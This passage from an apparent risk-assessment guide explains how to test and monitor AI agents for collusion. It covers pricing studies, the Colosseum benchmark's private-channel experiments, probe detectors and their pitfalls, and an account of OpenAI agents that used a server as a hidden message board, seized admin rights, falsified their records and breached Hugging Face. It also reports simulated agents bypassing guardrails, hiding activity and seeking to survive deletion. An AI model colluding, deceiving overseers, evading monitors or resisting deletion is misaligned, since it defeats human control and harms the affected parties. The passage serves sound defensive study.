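Emails about a price floor leave little doubt that the agents were trying to collude, but high prices alone are weak evidence of intent. An agent might charge too much because it has not yet found the most profitable price, or because it avoids large price changes. Fish and colleagues' definition of algorithmic collusion covers these cases too, because it includes any above-competitive result that learning programs reach without human design.

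Some of Fish and colleagues' results look more like error or caution than collusion. GPT-4 sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which would reduce a cartel's total profit. The punishments were also weak. With the profit-first instructions, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about one cent on average. With the other instructions, the response was about a fifth of a cent, yet prices still stayed well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also asked agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have weakened a cartel, but prices hardly changed.

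Keppo and colleagues have a better answer to this objection. Their agents could find the competitive price, coming within 5% of it when the market lasted only one round. The same model then charged the competitive price when instructed to focus on the short term, and 22% more when instructed to focus on the long term. Slow learning doesn't easily explain that difference, but caution might, if instructions about the long term make a model more careful. The researchers don't claim to know the mechanism, and point out that customers pay the same higher price whatever it is.

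*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* studied bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which price earns the most, and found that most practical versions settle at competitive prices. Prices stayed high only in very specific, symmetric settings, and less so with more competitors. A company that uses such an algorithm therefore has less reason to worry about collusion than one that lets a language model set its prices, although *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* and similar work treat above-competitive prices as a general concern.

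The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Hiding the rival's prices might break up a cartel, but it would do little to correct an agent that overcharges out of caution. That agent needs better instructions or more practice at finding the right price.

### Who the victim is

When agents keep prices high, their operator usually profits at its customers' expense. When bidders in an auction keep their bids low, the seller loses. An operator that monitors only its own profits would see its pricing agent's collusion as good performance.

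The operator may also have acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not. A careful merchant could accept that answer and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. The assessor should therefore name the victim in every threat statement. For the example company, a statement might read: "Our pricing agent and a competitor's could use their published prices to avoid undercutting each other, which would defeat our rule on independent pricing and overcharge our customers."

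The company can also be harmed if a rival's agent tricks its own into a bad agreement or if a regulator acts. In the United States, recent enforcement has focused on pricing algorithms that competitors share. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop marketing algorithms that use competitively sensitive information less than a year old or tied to active leases, according to LexBlog's *2025 antitrust round up* (2026). It did not admit liability. Fortune (2025) reported that the ten states in the lawsuit were not part of the settlement.

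State laws go further. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence a price, as Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. New York broadly prohibits software that sets rents using data from several unaffiliated landlords, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. LexBlog reports that a court has paused enforcement of the New York law against RealPage.

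These rules fit less well when separate agents only watch each other's public prices. Paul, Weiss' *Practical Takeaways from the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement* places the highest legal risk where an algorithm uses competitors' current, non-public information, which these agents don't need. Two sellers that feed public prices into the same language model might meet California's definition of a shared algorithm, but anyone bringing a case would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. Companies still have reason to be careful, since Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs people who understand how its pricing technology works.

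## Testing whether agents collude

An assessor can use the agents' motives to decide which coalitions to examine first, but has to run the agents together and watch them to find out whether they collude. The software company can start with the first entry on its threat list, in which a coder and the reviewer use comments in the code to get a flaw past the review.

The company first needs an intended goal it can score. "Review the code well" is too vague, so suppose the company plants known flaws in 200 of the coder's changes and counts how many the reviewer approves. It then puts the same 200 changes through the following runs.

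| Run | Do comments reach the reviewer? | Instructions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | No | The usual ones | Count ordinary mistakes |
| Unprompted | Yes | The usual ones | See whether the agents collude on their own |
| Prompted | Yes | Help each other get changes approved | See whether the agents can collude and whether the test notices |
| Prompted, channel closed | No | Help each other get changes approved | See whether the agents find another route |

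Say the reviewer approves 20 flawed changes in the control, 24 in the unprompted run and 90 in the prompted run. The four extra approvals in the unprompted run could easily be chance, and rerunning the control would show how much the count varies on its own. The 90 approvals show that the agents can collude through comments and that the test can detect it. If the prompted count had also been about 20, the low unprompted count would have meant little, because the agents might have been colluding in a way the test doesn't detect. If the prompted count stays near 90 with the comments removed, the agents have a channel that the company left off its map.

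The unprompted run measures propensity, or how often the agents collude when they could. If a small test finds no collusion, it only puts an upper limit on that rate. The company should also keep everything the agents write during the runs, because a count of approvals doesn't show why the reviewer approved a change. It still needs the count, since a message about approving a change doesn't prove that the reviewer approved it.

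### Regret and coalition advantage

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both talk and action in teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate. In one of its three settings, the agents act for software engineers dividing up tasks. Each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours. The agents talk for several rounds, and then each claims one task or none. The team gains points for finishing tasks, especially important ones, and loses points when an engineer is badly suited to a task or two agents claim the same one. In the other two settings, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies through hospitals.

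The score is a formula, so the researchers can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Let F be the team's score. A coalition S of two or more agents is collusive if

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_R) ≥ Δ,

where x* is the best set of choices for the team, x_S is what the coalition chose, and x_R is what the remaining agents chose, which the formula holds fixed. The assessor picks the amount Δ, which must be above zero. Teams of language models rarely find the best solution, so in practice x* stands for the result of a normal run.

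This definition covers harm to the team. To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret. Regret is the best score the agent could have got if everyone else's choices had stayed the same, minus its actual score. Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of agents inside it.

Suppose three coders each need one hour on a shared test machine. The table gives the points each coder would earn at each hour. If two coders choose the same hour, neither can use the machine or earn any points.

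| Hour | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 10:00 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 11:00 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 12:00 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best schedule puts C at 9:00, A at 10:00 and B at 11:00, for a total of 23 points. Instead, A and B privately agree to take 9:00 and 10:00 and tell C that the machine is closed at 11:00, so C takes 12:00. The total is now 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, a loss of 5, so A and B are collusive for any Δ up to 5. Neither A nor B could have done better given what the others chose, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 6 at 11:00 but earned 2, so its regret is 4. The coalition advantage is 4 − 0 = 4.

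Now suppose A and B take the same two hours but don't lie, and C takes 11:00. The total is 22. C has no regret, because 11:00 was the best hour left, so the coalition advantage is zero. But compared with the best schedule, A and B together gain three points and C loses four, which is weak collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' formula. Coalition advantage doesn't detect this because it compares C's points only with what C could still have earned after A and B had chosen. An assessor who relies on this measure should also compare each agent's points with its points in the control run.

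The assessor also can't tell from these numbers whether an agent lied or made a mistake. If C had misread the calendar and picked 12:00, the loss would still be 5 and the advantage 4. The matched control addresses this because agents misread calendars with or without a private channel, so most of that error cancels out when the assessor subtracts one result from the other.

### When the agents' words and actions disagree

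Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion in the agents' messages by having a separate model, GPT-5.4, rate them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion). It rated them using three differently worded questions, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Comparing this average with coalition advantage gives four possible results.

| | The coalition gains | The coalition doesn't gain |
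|---|---|---|
| Messages indicate collusion | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages don't indicate collusion | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Rose and colleagues found that agents often coordinate without saying so, which means collusion can be hidden. A finding of hidden collusion can also be a false alarm if the coalition was lucky or the judge overlooked something.

In attempted collusion, the agents make a plan but gain nothing from it. They may both go for the same task, or the outsiders may not do what the plan requires. When two agents running on Kimi K2 failed in this way, the researchers let them choose first to check whether others had been taking the good tasks before them. This made little difference. The colluders had better choices available but did not take them.

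Nakamura and colleagues also separate what the agents were told to want from what they seem to want. They imagine an agent that maximises

(1 − λ) × the team's score + λ × the coalition's score.

An agent with λ = 0 cares only about the team, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the coalition. The assessor uses λ to describe the agents, once from their instructions and once from their behaviour; the agents never calculate it. Collusion is unprompted if λ is zero based on the instructions but above zero based on the behaviour.

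The judge's ratings match people's reasonably well but not perfectly. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts without knowing which run each came from. An agreement of 1 means that two raters ranked the transcripts in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. For the simplest question, the judge's agreement with the other raters was 0.63, and a person's was 0.67. For a question about tampering with other agents' decisions, the figures were 0.42 and 0.66. The difference between the judge and a person was not statistically significant on any question, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule one out. A smaller judge model gave lower scores to the same kind of conversation.

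A harder problem is that teammates who talk privately can sound like colluders. In one unprompted exchange, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming, suggests a different one for the partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This is probably just good teamwork. On the judge's simplest scale, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a small rise in the score may only mean that two agents did some ordinary planning in private.

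### What 19 models did with a private channel

In the main experiment's control run, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the unprompted run, the researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, with the same instructions and no hint about its purpose. In the prompted run, they told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint score. They tested each model twice on each of ten versions of the problem.

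| Change from the control run | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a private channel. Eleven of 19 is a majority, but the researchers counted any rise at all in coalition advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss. There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 equally likely ways for 19 tosses to come out, and 169,766 of them contain 11 or more heads. The probability of seeing at least 11 rises by chance is therefore 0.32. For 15 or more it is 5,036/524,288, or about 0.01. The prompted result is hard to put down to luck, but the unprompted one isn't. (The coin toss is a simplification,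 because all the models faced the same ten versions of the problem and their results may be related.)

The researchers' own significance tests support this. With the private channel and no prompting, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. The judge's score rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the agents' talk did change. Most of that rise came from increases of less than a point across many models, so only two models reached a full point.

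The paper interprets these results in two incompatible ways. The main text describes unprompted collusion as mostly hidden, since 11 models showed gains in their actions but only two raised the judge's score by a point. The appendix, which contains the significance tests, describes it as mainly attempted. The appendix's interpretation is better supported, because the agents' talk changed reliably, while their actions did not.

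One model may be an exception. When the researchers extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 to 50 versions of the problem, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its rise in the first ten was high, and a high result in so few versions is usually partly luck. If the 50 versions include the original ten, the average still reflects some of that luck, and the 40 new versions alone would be a fairer test. Nakamura and colleagues call the result exploratory and did not repeat the extended test for other models because of the cost.

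Models whose agents talk more like colluders do not reliably gain more from colluding. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in the judge's score and the change in the agents' gains was −0.24 without prompting and −0.14 with it, and neither differs clearly from zero. The judge's scores may also partly reflect style. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and their score did not change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agents were wordier and more eager to coordinate, and their score rose. A company that chose between models by reading transcripts alone could easily pick the one whose agents gain more from colluding.

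Smaller models tended to gain more from the private channel than larger ones, but this pattern is tentative because the overall effect was so weak. Of the six models tested in all three settings, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently had a low coalition advantage, even when told to collude. The models named in the paper are older than those that attacked Hugging Face, so a company using newer models would have to run the test again. All the experiments in the paper cost about $2,000, so the company could afford to do this.

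Simple instructions are enough for the prompted run. In a comparison using Kimi K2, telling the agents to maximise their joint score produced a larger coalition advantage than urging them to deceive and manipulate the others.

### Which roles give a coalition power

The hospital setting tests whether it matters who belongs to the coalition. Most agents each run one department, such as surgery or radiology, and schedule its patients. One agent, the provisioner, moves supplies such as anaesthetics between hospitals. The team scores well when patients finish treatment quickly, and loses points when a treatment step goes unscheduled or a department lacks the supplies for it.

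Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions different aims and ran each with and without the provisioner as a member. The table gives the team's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst. (The misled schedule in the example of the three coders would score 5/23, or 0.22.)

| Aim of the coalition | Provisioner included | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without hurting the team | 0.04 to 0.09 | Close to normal |
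| Gain at any cost | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Hurt the team, even at its own expense | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.20 |

Coalitions with the provisioner mostly got what they wanted. When they tried to help themselves, their own regret stayed between 0.02 and 0.08, they usually ended up ahead of the outsiders, and the team did as well as it did without a coalition. Departments that tried to gain quietly on their own had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32, so they achieved little.

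When a self-serving coalition includes the provisioner, the team's total is barely lower than in a normal run. An operator who tracks only that total would not notice the coalition, and the definition based on Δ would not cover it.

These results measure the agents' ability to collude, not their propensity to do so. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the colluders, refined them by hand over several rounds and adapted some of them to each role. Part of the provisioner's success could come from better instructions, and each condition used only five versions of the problem. Still, the provisioner has a clear advantage because every department depends on its supplies. In the software company, the reviewer and the planner hold similar positions, since every change needs the reviewer's approval and every coder works from the planner's tasks. A company that can do only a few prompted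 runs should use them to test coalitions that include the reviewer or the planner.

### Persuasion and the shape of the network

A coalition can also try to influence outsiders. Nakamura and colleagues told colluders to present bad choices as helpful advice, to claim authority, or to offer favours and ask for something in return. They tested these tactics with three models and three network shapes. One let all agents talk to each other, one routed all messages through a central agent, and one linked agents at random.

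The researchers report that persuasion generally helps the coalition, because at least one tactic lowered its regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and network. With three tactics to choose from, that would not be surprising even if persuasion did nothing. The run without persuasion would have the lowest regret of the four about a quarter of the time, so at least one tactic would appear to work in about seven of the nine combinations. Average regret fell in 13 of the 27 trials of a tactic and rose in 14, which is also consistent with persuasion having no effect.

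Claims of authority and offers of favours sometimes backfired, raising the coalition's regret to as much as 2.65 and 2.77 times its level without persuasion, respectively. Judging by the conversation logs, this seems to have happened because the colluders had all gone after the same task. Misleading advice was less risky, raising regret to about 1.4 times that level at worst, but it helped in only five of the nine combinations, the same number as claims of authority.

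The meeting experiment tested how a lie spreads. Several agents repeated the same false claim about one victim, for example that it would be away all week. On most networks, the other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the schedule as a whole suffered less than this might suggest. When each liar chose a different victim, the schedule suffered more but fewer agents believed the lies, especially on networks where any agent could reach any other in one or two steps. Honest agents there could compare a claim with what their neighbours knew.

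The liars in this experiment were following instructions, so it doesn't measure how often agents would start lying on their own. It is useful to the software company because it shows that the number of liars matters. Four coders who all tell the reviewer that a test is unnecessary will probably be more convincing than one, and an evaluation with a single coder would miss this.

### Agents told to do harm, and agents left alone for weeks

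Other researchers have studied larger groups over longer periods, but with less control over what causes what. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), Ren and colleagues gave groups of agents a malicious aim from the start and had them spread misinformation or commit fraud on simulated online platforms. Groups without a central leader did more damage than groups with one because their members could adapt, including when the platform began to flag their posts. The study helps estimate how much harm a coalition could do, but not how likely one is to form, because it didn't include a comparison run without the malicious prompt. According to Nakamura and colleagues, studies of this type also don't calculate what the same agents would have achieved by acting differently.

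Emergence AI, a company that helps businesses build AI applications, placed agents together in simulated societies. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that the company ran eight simulations in which agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. 杨, in *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, reports seven simulations, each starting from an identical world and running for 16 days. Each world ran on a different model or models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers then introduced disruptions such as phishing attacks and false information.

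The agents accepted false claims from one another without checking them and voted to "kill" one of the group. They tried to hide some of their activity, and when they thought people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. They also developed a way of talking that the researchers found hard to follow.

Not all of this is collusion. A group that votes a certain way because of a false rumour has made a shared mistake, as the AI Village agents did with their imaginary list. Concealing activity and planning to survive deletion are closer to collusion, if two or more agents did them together.

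The hard-to-follow talk is also weak evidence of secrecy. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) gives the example of "the ledger remembers", a phrase that agents used more than 5,000 times to warn each other that their conduct was on record. Human workplaces produce jargon similarly. Such jargon can still defeat a control, since an engineer or a judge model that reads every message may miss what the agents have agreed. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, distinguished observing agents from understanding them.

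Comparing worlds can show that some models behave worse than others under the same disruptions. To show that the disruptions caused the behaviour, Emergence would also need undisturbed copies of the same worlds. The company's researchers point out that agents change over 16 days anyway as they adapt to one another. The length of the simulations is still a strength. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took hours or days to develop mailboxes, leaders and signatures, and a test that ends after a few rounds of conversation is too short for these to emerge.

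### What the controlled tests leave out

Each agent in Colosseum makes its decisions in a single short episode, with no memory of earlier episodes and no later ones in which to return a favour or punish a betrayal. Cartels rely on such favours and punishments to hold together. In most teams, all the agents also ran on the same model, so a company whose coding and reviewing agents run on models from different developers can't assume that the results apply to them.

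The researchers also knew which agents might form a coalition, because they had set up the private channel themselves, but an assessor usually doesn't know this. The software company's eight agents form 28 pairs, and if it tested each pair at the usual 5% significance level, it could expect one or two false alarms (28 × 0.05 = 1.4) even if no agents were colluding. It should therefore use the threat list to decide in advance which pairs to test, and repeat any positive result on new tasks. Agents may not need a private channel to find each other. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some models can recognise a willing partner through ordinary-looking public conversation.

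Another difficulty, which Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, is that the private channel gives two agents not only secrecy but also more opportunity to talk than the rest of the team has. Agents that can exchange extra messages will often coordinate better for innocent reasons. An assessor could add a run in which the same two agents get an extra channel that everybody can read. If their advantage rises as much as it does with the private channel, secrecy isn't the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the other agents would learn something from the extra messages and might choose better themselves.

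Finally, models may behave differently when they notice that they are in a test. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure this, but they tried to make it less likely by basing the tasks on real work and letting the agents interact freely. An agent asked to share out tasks among invented engineers for points could still become suspicious. The software company can make its test more realistic by building it from real changes to its own code and running it through the system its agents use every day. It should also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. It should discount the result if it finds many, but finding none is only mildly reassuring, since a model can notice a test without writing that down.

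## Detecting and investigating collusion in running systems

The software company can test a few pairs of agents for a few hours, but in daily use the same agents may work together for months, in conditions nobody thought to test. It therefore has to monitor its eight agents as they work and keep records that would let an investigator reconstruct what they did.

### What to record

Messages are the easiest records to read. If a coder tells the reviewer that a slow test always passes, the company can find the comment, its author and its date. But agents often coordinate without saying so, and they may use a channel that nobody logs. According to METR, OpenAI estimates that the main message board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through its package server in July. A copy of the board doesn't include the files that agents exchanged on outside services.

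Records of actions and outcomes don't depend on what the agents write. The company might notice that the reviewer has skipped a test, or that it approves one coder's work far more often than the others'. Some of this evidence comes too late, because the company may learn of a bad approval only when customers' data leaks. It also doesn't show whether the agents colluded, since a reviewer may miss a flaw for the same reason the coder did.

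The company should log who writes to each shared file or cache and who reads it next. This can link two agents that never exchange a message, and unusual volume is a warning even if nobody understands the contents. The part of OpenAI's package server that housed the message board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had posted for each other. METR's first look suggested that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary software installation, so anyone who had browsed the server would probably have seen that something was wrong. A log of shared state is less useful when the contents look normal, as a misleading code comment does, and useless when agents cooperate without a channel.

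The last source is the model's internal activity, of which its written reasoning is the easiest part to read. The agents in July wrote openly about their plans, and METR found that they wanted to alter the record of their actions but not of their reasoning. OpenAI now has AI monitors read such reasoning along with the agents' actions, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim already knowing what the attack looked like, and it gives no false-alarm rate. A model may also act on a plan it never writes down, so researchers have tried to read its internal states directly.

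### What activation probes detect

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to detect, for example, whether the model is lying. Rose and colleagues ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores.

According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), this method distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents.

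Mohsin and Rahman argue that these detectors had an easy test, because all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been told to collude. For a harder test, they simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The agents talk for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a worse one. At some point, one or more agents receive a secret instruction to push the worse option without being noticed. If several receive it, they also get a private channel. The main comparison has 1,000 attempts at collusion, 412 of them successful, and 1,900 discussions without collusion. In 300 of those 1,900, some agents receive the same secret instruction plus a note that they have decided to refuse.

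The first pitfall is outcome leakage. A detector that scores a discussion after the vote can read the result. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. Two language models that judged the conversations scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The software company would have the same problem if it tested a monitor on changes the reviewer had already approved, since the monitor might be detecting only the approval. The company should have the monitor score each change before the reviewer decides, and should include failed attempts in the test.

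The second pitfall, instruction presence, is more serious. Two detectors mostly picked up that an agent had been told to collude, whether or not it had complied. A probe of the type used by Rose and colleagues could not separate colluders from agents that had refused the same instruction (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

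Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe, including refusers among its examples of honest agents. Before the vote, it caught 86% of attempts while flagging 1% of honest discussions, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model had processed and scored the same public messages again, that AUROC fell to 0.61. With the instruction included, the probe also flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders never acted on the instruction.

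Part of the drop may have occurred simply because the probe was never trained on inputs with the instruction removed. The AUROC also stayed higher, between 0.75 and 0.80, on a code-review task and with two other models. The probe therefore relies mostly, but not entirely, on the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman call the third pitfall the public-record ceiling. Researchers often show that a probe beats a monitor that reads the conversation, but on this view the probe's advantage mainly reflects how little evidence the conversation contains. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also tested how much a reader could learn from the agents' public positions, by labelling which option each message supported and training a classifier on the labels. The classifier caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

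But three of the text monitors in the same paper exceeded this apparent 5% ceiling, catching between 18% and 25% of attempts, presumably because they also used cues such as tone. The silent attempts mostly failed and made up only 19% of the successful attempts.

Some trace of the agent's own decision remains. In another experiment, agents received the same instruction and chose whether to follow it. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers after the instruction was removed, with an AUROC of 0.73. But it caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not help.

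The software company will not be telling its coders to collude, so the result that matters most to it is about agents that collude without being told to. Mohsin and Rahman tested their strongest probe on conversations from another study in which agents had colluded openly on their own. The probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89.

Probes may be more useful for finding an instruction that the operator can't see, such as one an outsider planted in an agent's input, or a goal that someone trained into a model. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents, the strongest probe identified them with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the agents were given no instruction to collude. However, at the alarm threshold from the earlier experiments, it also flagged 21 to 28% of the comparison groups without that goal. Probes also need access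 to the model's activations, which a company doesn't have if it uses a closed model through an API.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose the company's agents have 10,000 interactions in a month, of which 50 are collusive, and a monitor catches 90% of the collusive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Collusive | Honest | Total |
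|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms (18%) are real. Catching every collusive interaction would raise that share only to 20%, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 31%. If five of the 10,000 interactions were collusive, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

The company also can't assume that a monitor will keep its advertised false-alarm rate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and code-review tasks without changing its threshold, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. At 4%, the company would have 398 false alarms instead of 199. It can correct the threshold using its own agents' ordinary work, if that work is mostly honest.

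An alarm should therefore lead to a second check. If that check confirms 80% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 36 real alarms and about 10 false ones remain. Now 78% of the alarms are real, but nine genuine cases have been dropped. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second probe that also reacts to the presence of an instruction would confirm most of the first one's errors. It would be better to give the flagged code to a reviewer that has had no contact with the coder.

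The company can also look for patterns across alarms. If the 199 false alarms were spread evenly across the 28 pairs of agents, each pair would have about seven, and a pair with 40 would stand out. The coders deal with the reviewer far more often than with the deployment agent, so the company should compare each pair's alarms with its number of interactions.

How fast to act depends on the possible harm. Holding back a flagged code change for a day usually does little harm, but an agent that may be breaking into another company's servers has to be stopped at once. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 244 alarms would take 122 hours, so a rule like this has to be limited to the most serious ones.

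Reviewing only the alarms will never uncover the five missed cases, and a random sample of 200 unflagged interactions would have only about a 10% chance of including even one. Planting known examples of collusion and counting how many the monitor catches is more efficient, though it gives little evidence about kinds of collusion that nobody thought to plant.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

A monitor can work and still prevent nothing. OpenAI's staff saw signs of its agents' conduct three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

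| Date | What it showed | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the research network and using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines | A security monitoring tool, then the responders on call | The responders advised that the test did not have to stop |
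| July 4–5 | Agents had overloaded the server and had administrator rights over it | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |

The June alert was the best opportunity to intervene. Agents had gained administrator rights the day before and kept using them until the outage on July 4. The monitoring tool detected the scanning, and the responders correctly traced it to the test and the message board. A more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome, because the responders already knew the alarm was real.

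OpenAI does not explain why work continued in May or June. Its repairs after the outage would have been a reasonable basis for restarting if the server had been the only problem. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board, which the responders had identified eight days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the June responders misjudged the danger or lacked the authority to stop a test.

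Pressure to release models may have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the newest models were not being monitored properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The exchange was about monitoring in general, so it does not explain the decisions on the three warnings.

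The attack then went unnoticed at OpenAI for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, faults the company's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the test. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins while investigating the same attack. Comparing evidence with a victim can reveal a connection that neither side would find alone.

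OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the June test, since nobody could have shown that the alarm was false. The software company could go further by listing in advance the findings that always stop work, starting with any channel between agents that isn't on its map.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

No outside party has checked OpenAI's account of the warnings. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine only what the agents did and why, not OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Within those limits, the investigation is the best example so far of how to reconstruct collusion on a large scale.

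The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and also spoke to nine of its researchers. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search them for particular behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping peers. This used roughly $400,000 of prepaid credits for running OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, but METR took no payment.

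METR's most useful check tested whether the evidence was complete. By the end of the first visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six, and estimated from a larger sample that the set of transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

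OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators repeated the check with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as 94.6%. Some transcripts have gaps, so METR estimates that the transcripts record a little over 90% of the activity.

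With the fuller set, the investigators discovered on their third visit that agents had falsified records of their own actions. The investigators' earlier search for deception had missed this falsification. An operator that chooses transcripts by looking for the kind of misconduct it already suspects may miss other kinds in the same way.

The investigators also had to work out when each action happened, because the transcripts did not always say. They used moments when an agent had happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. When they tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them, the typical error was 12 seconds. The method did worse where clock readings were scarce, and one estimate was about nine hours off.

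The weakest part of the method was the AI analysts. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, when an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analyst that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked for a review, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, even though that approval came from the other colluders.

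METR found no clear case of an analyst lying. But Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about collusion could make Sol more likely to collude. People checked some of the analysts' work, but the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the underlying messages were hard to understand without context. Having another developer's model reread a random sample would have helped show which conclusions depended on Sol.

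### Keeping evidence that agents cannot alter

The agents could edit some logs on the machines where they worked, and many did. This did not affect METR's transcripts because a separate system recorded them. The software company should likewise send its records to a store where its agents can add entries but never change or delete them, and keep the logins for the store and the monitoring system away from the agents. Axios reports that on July 19 OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

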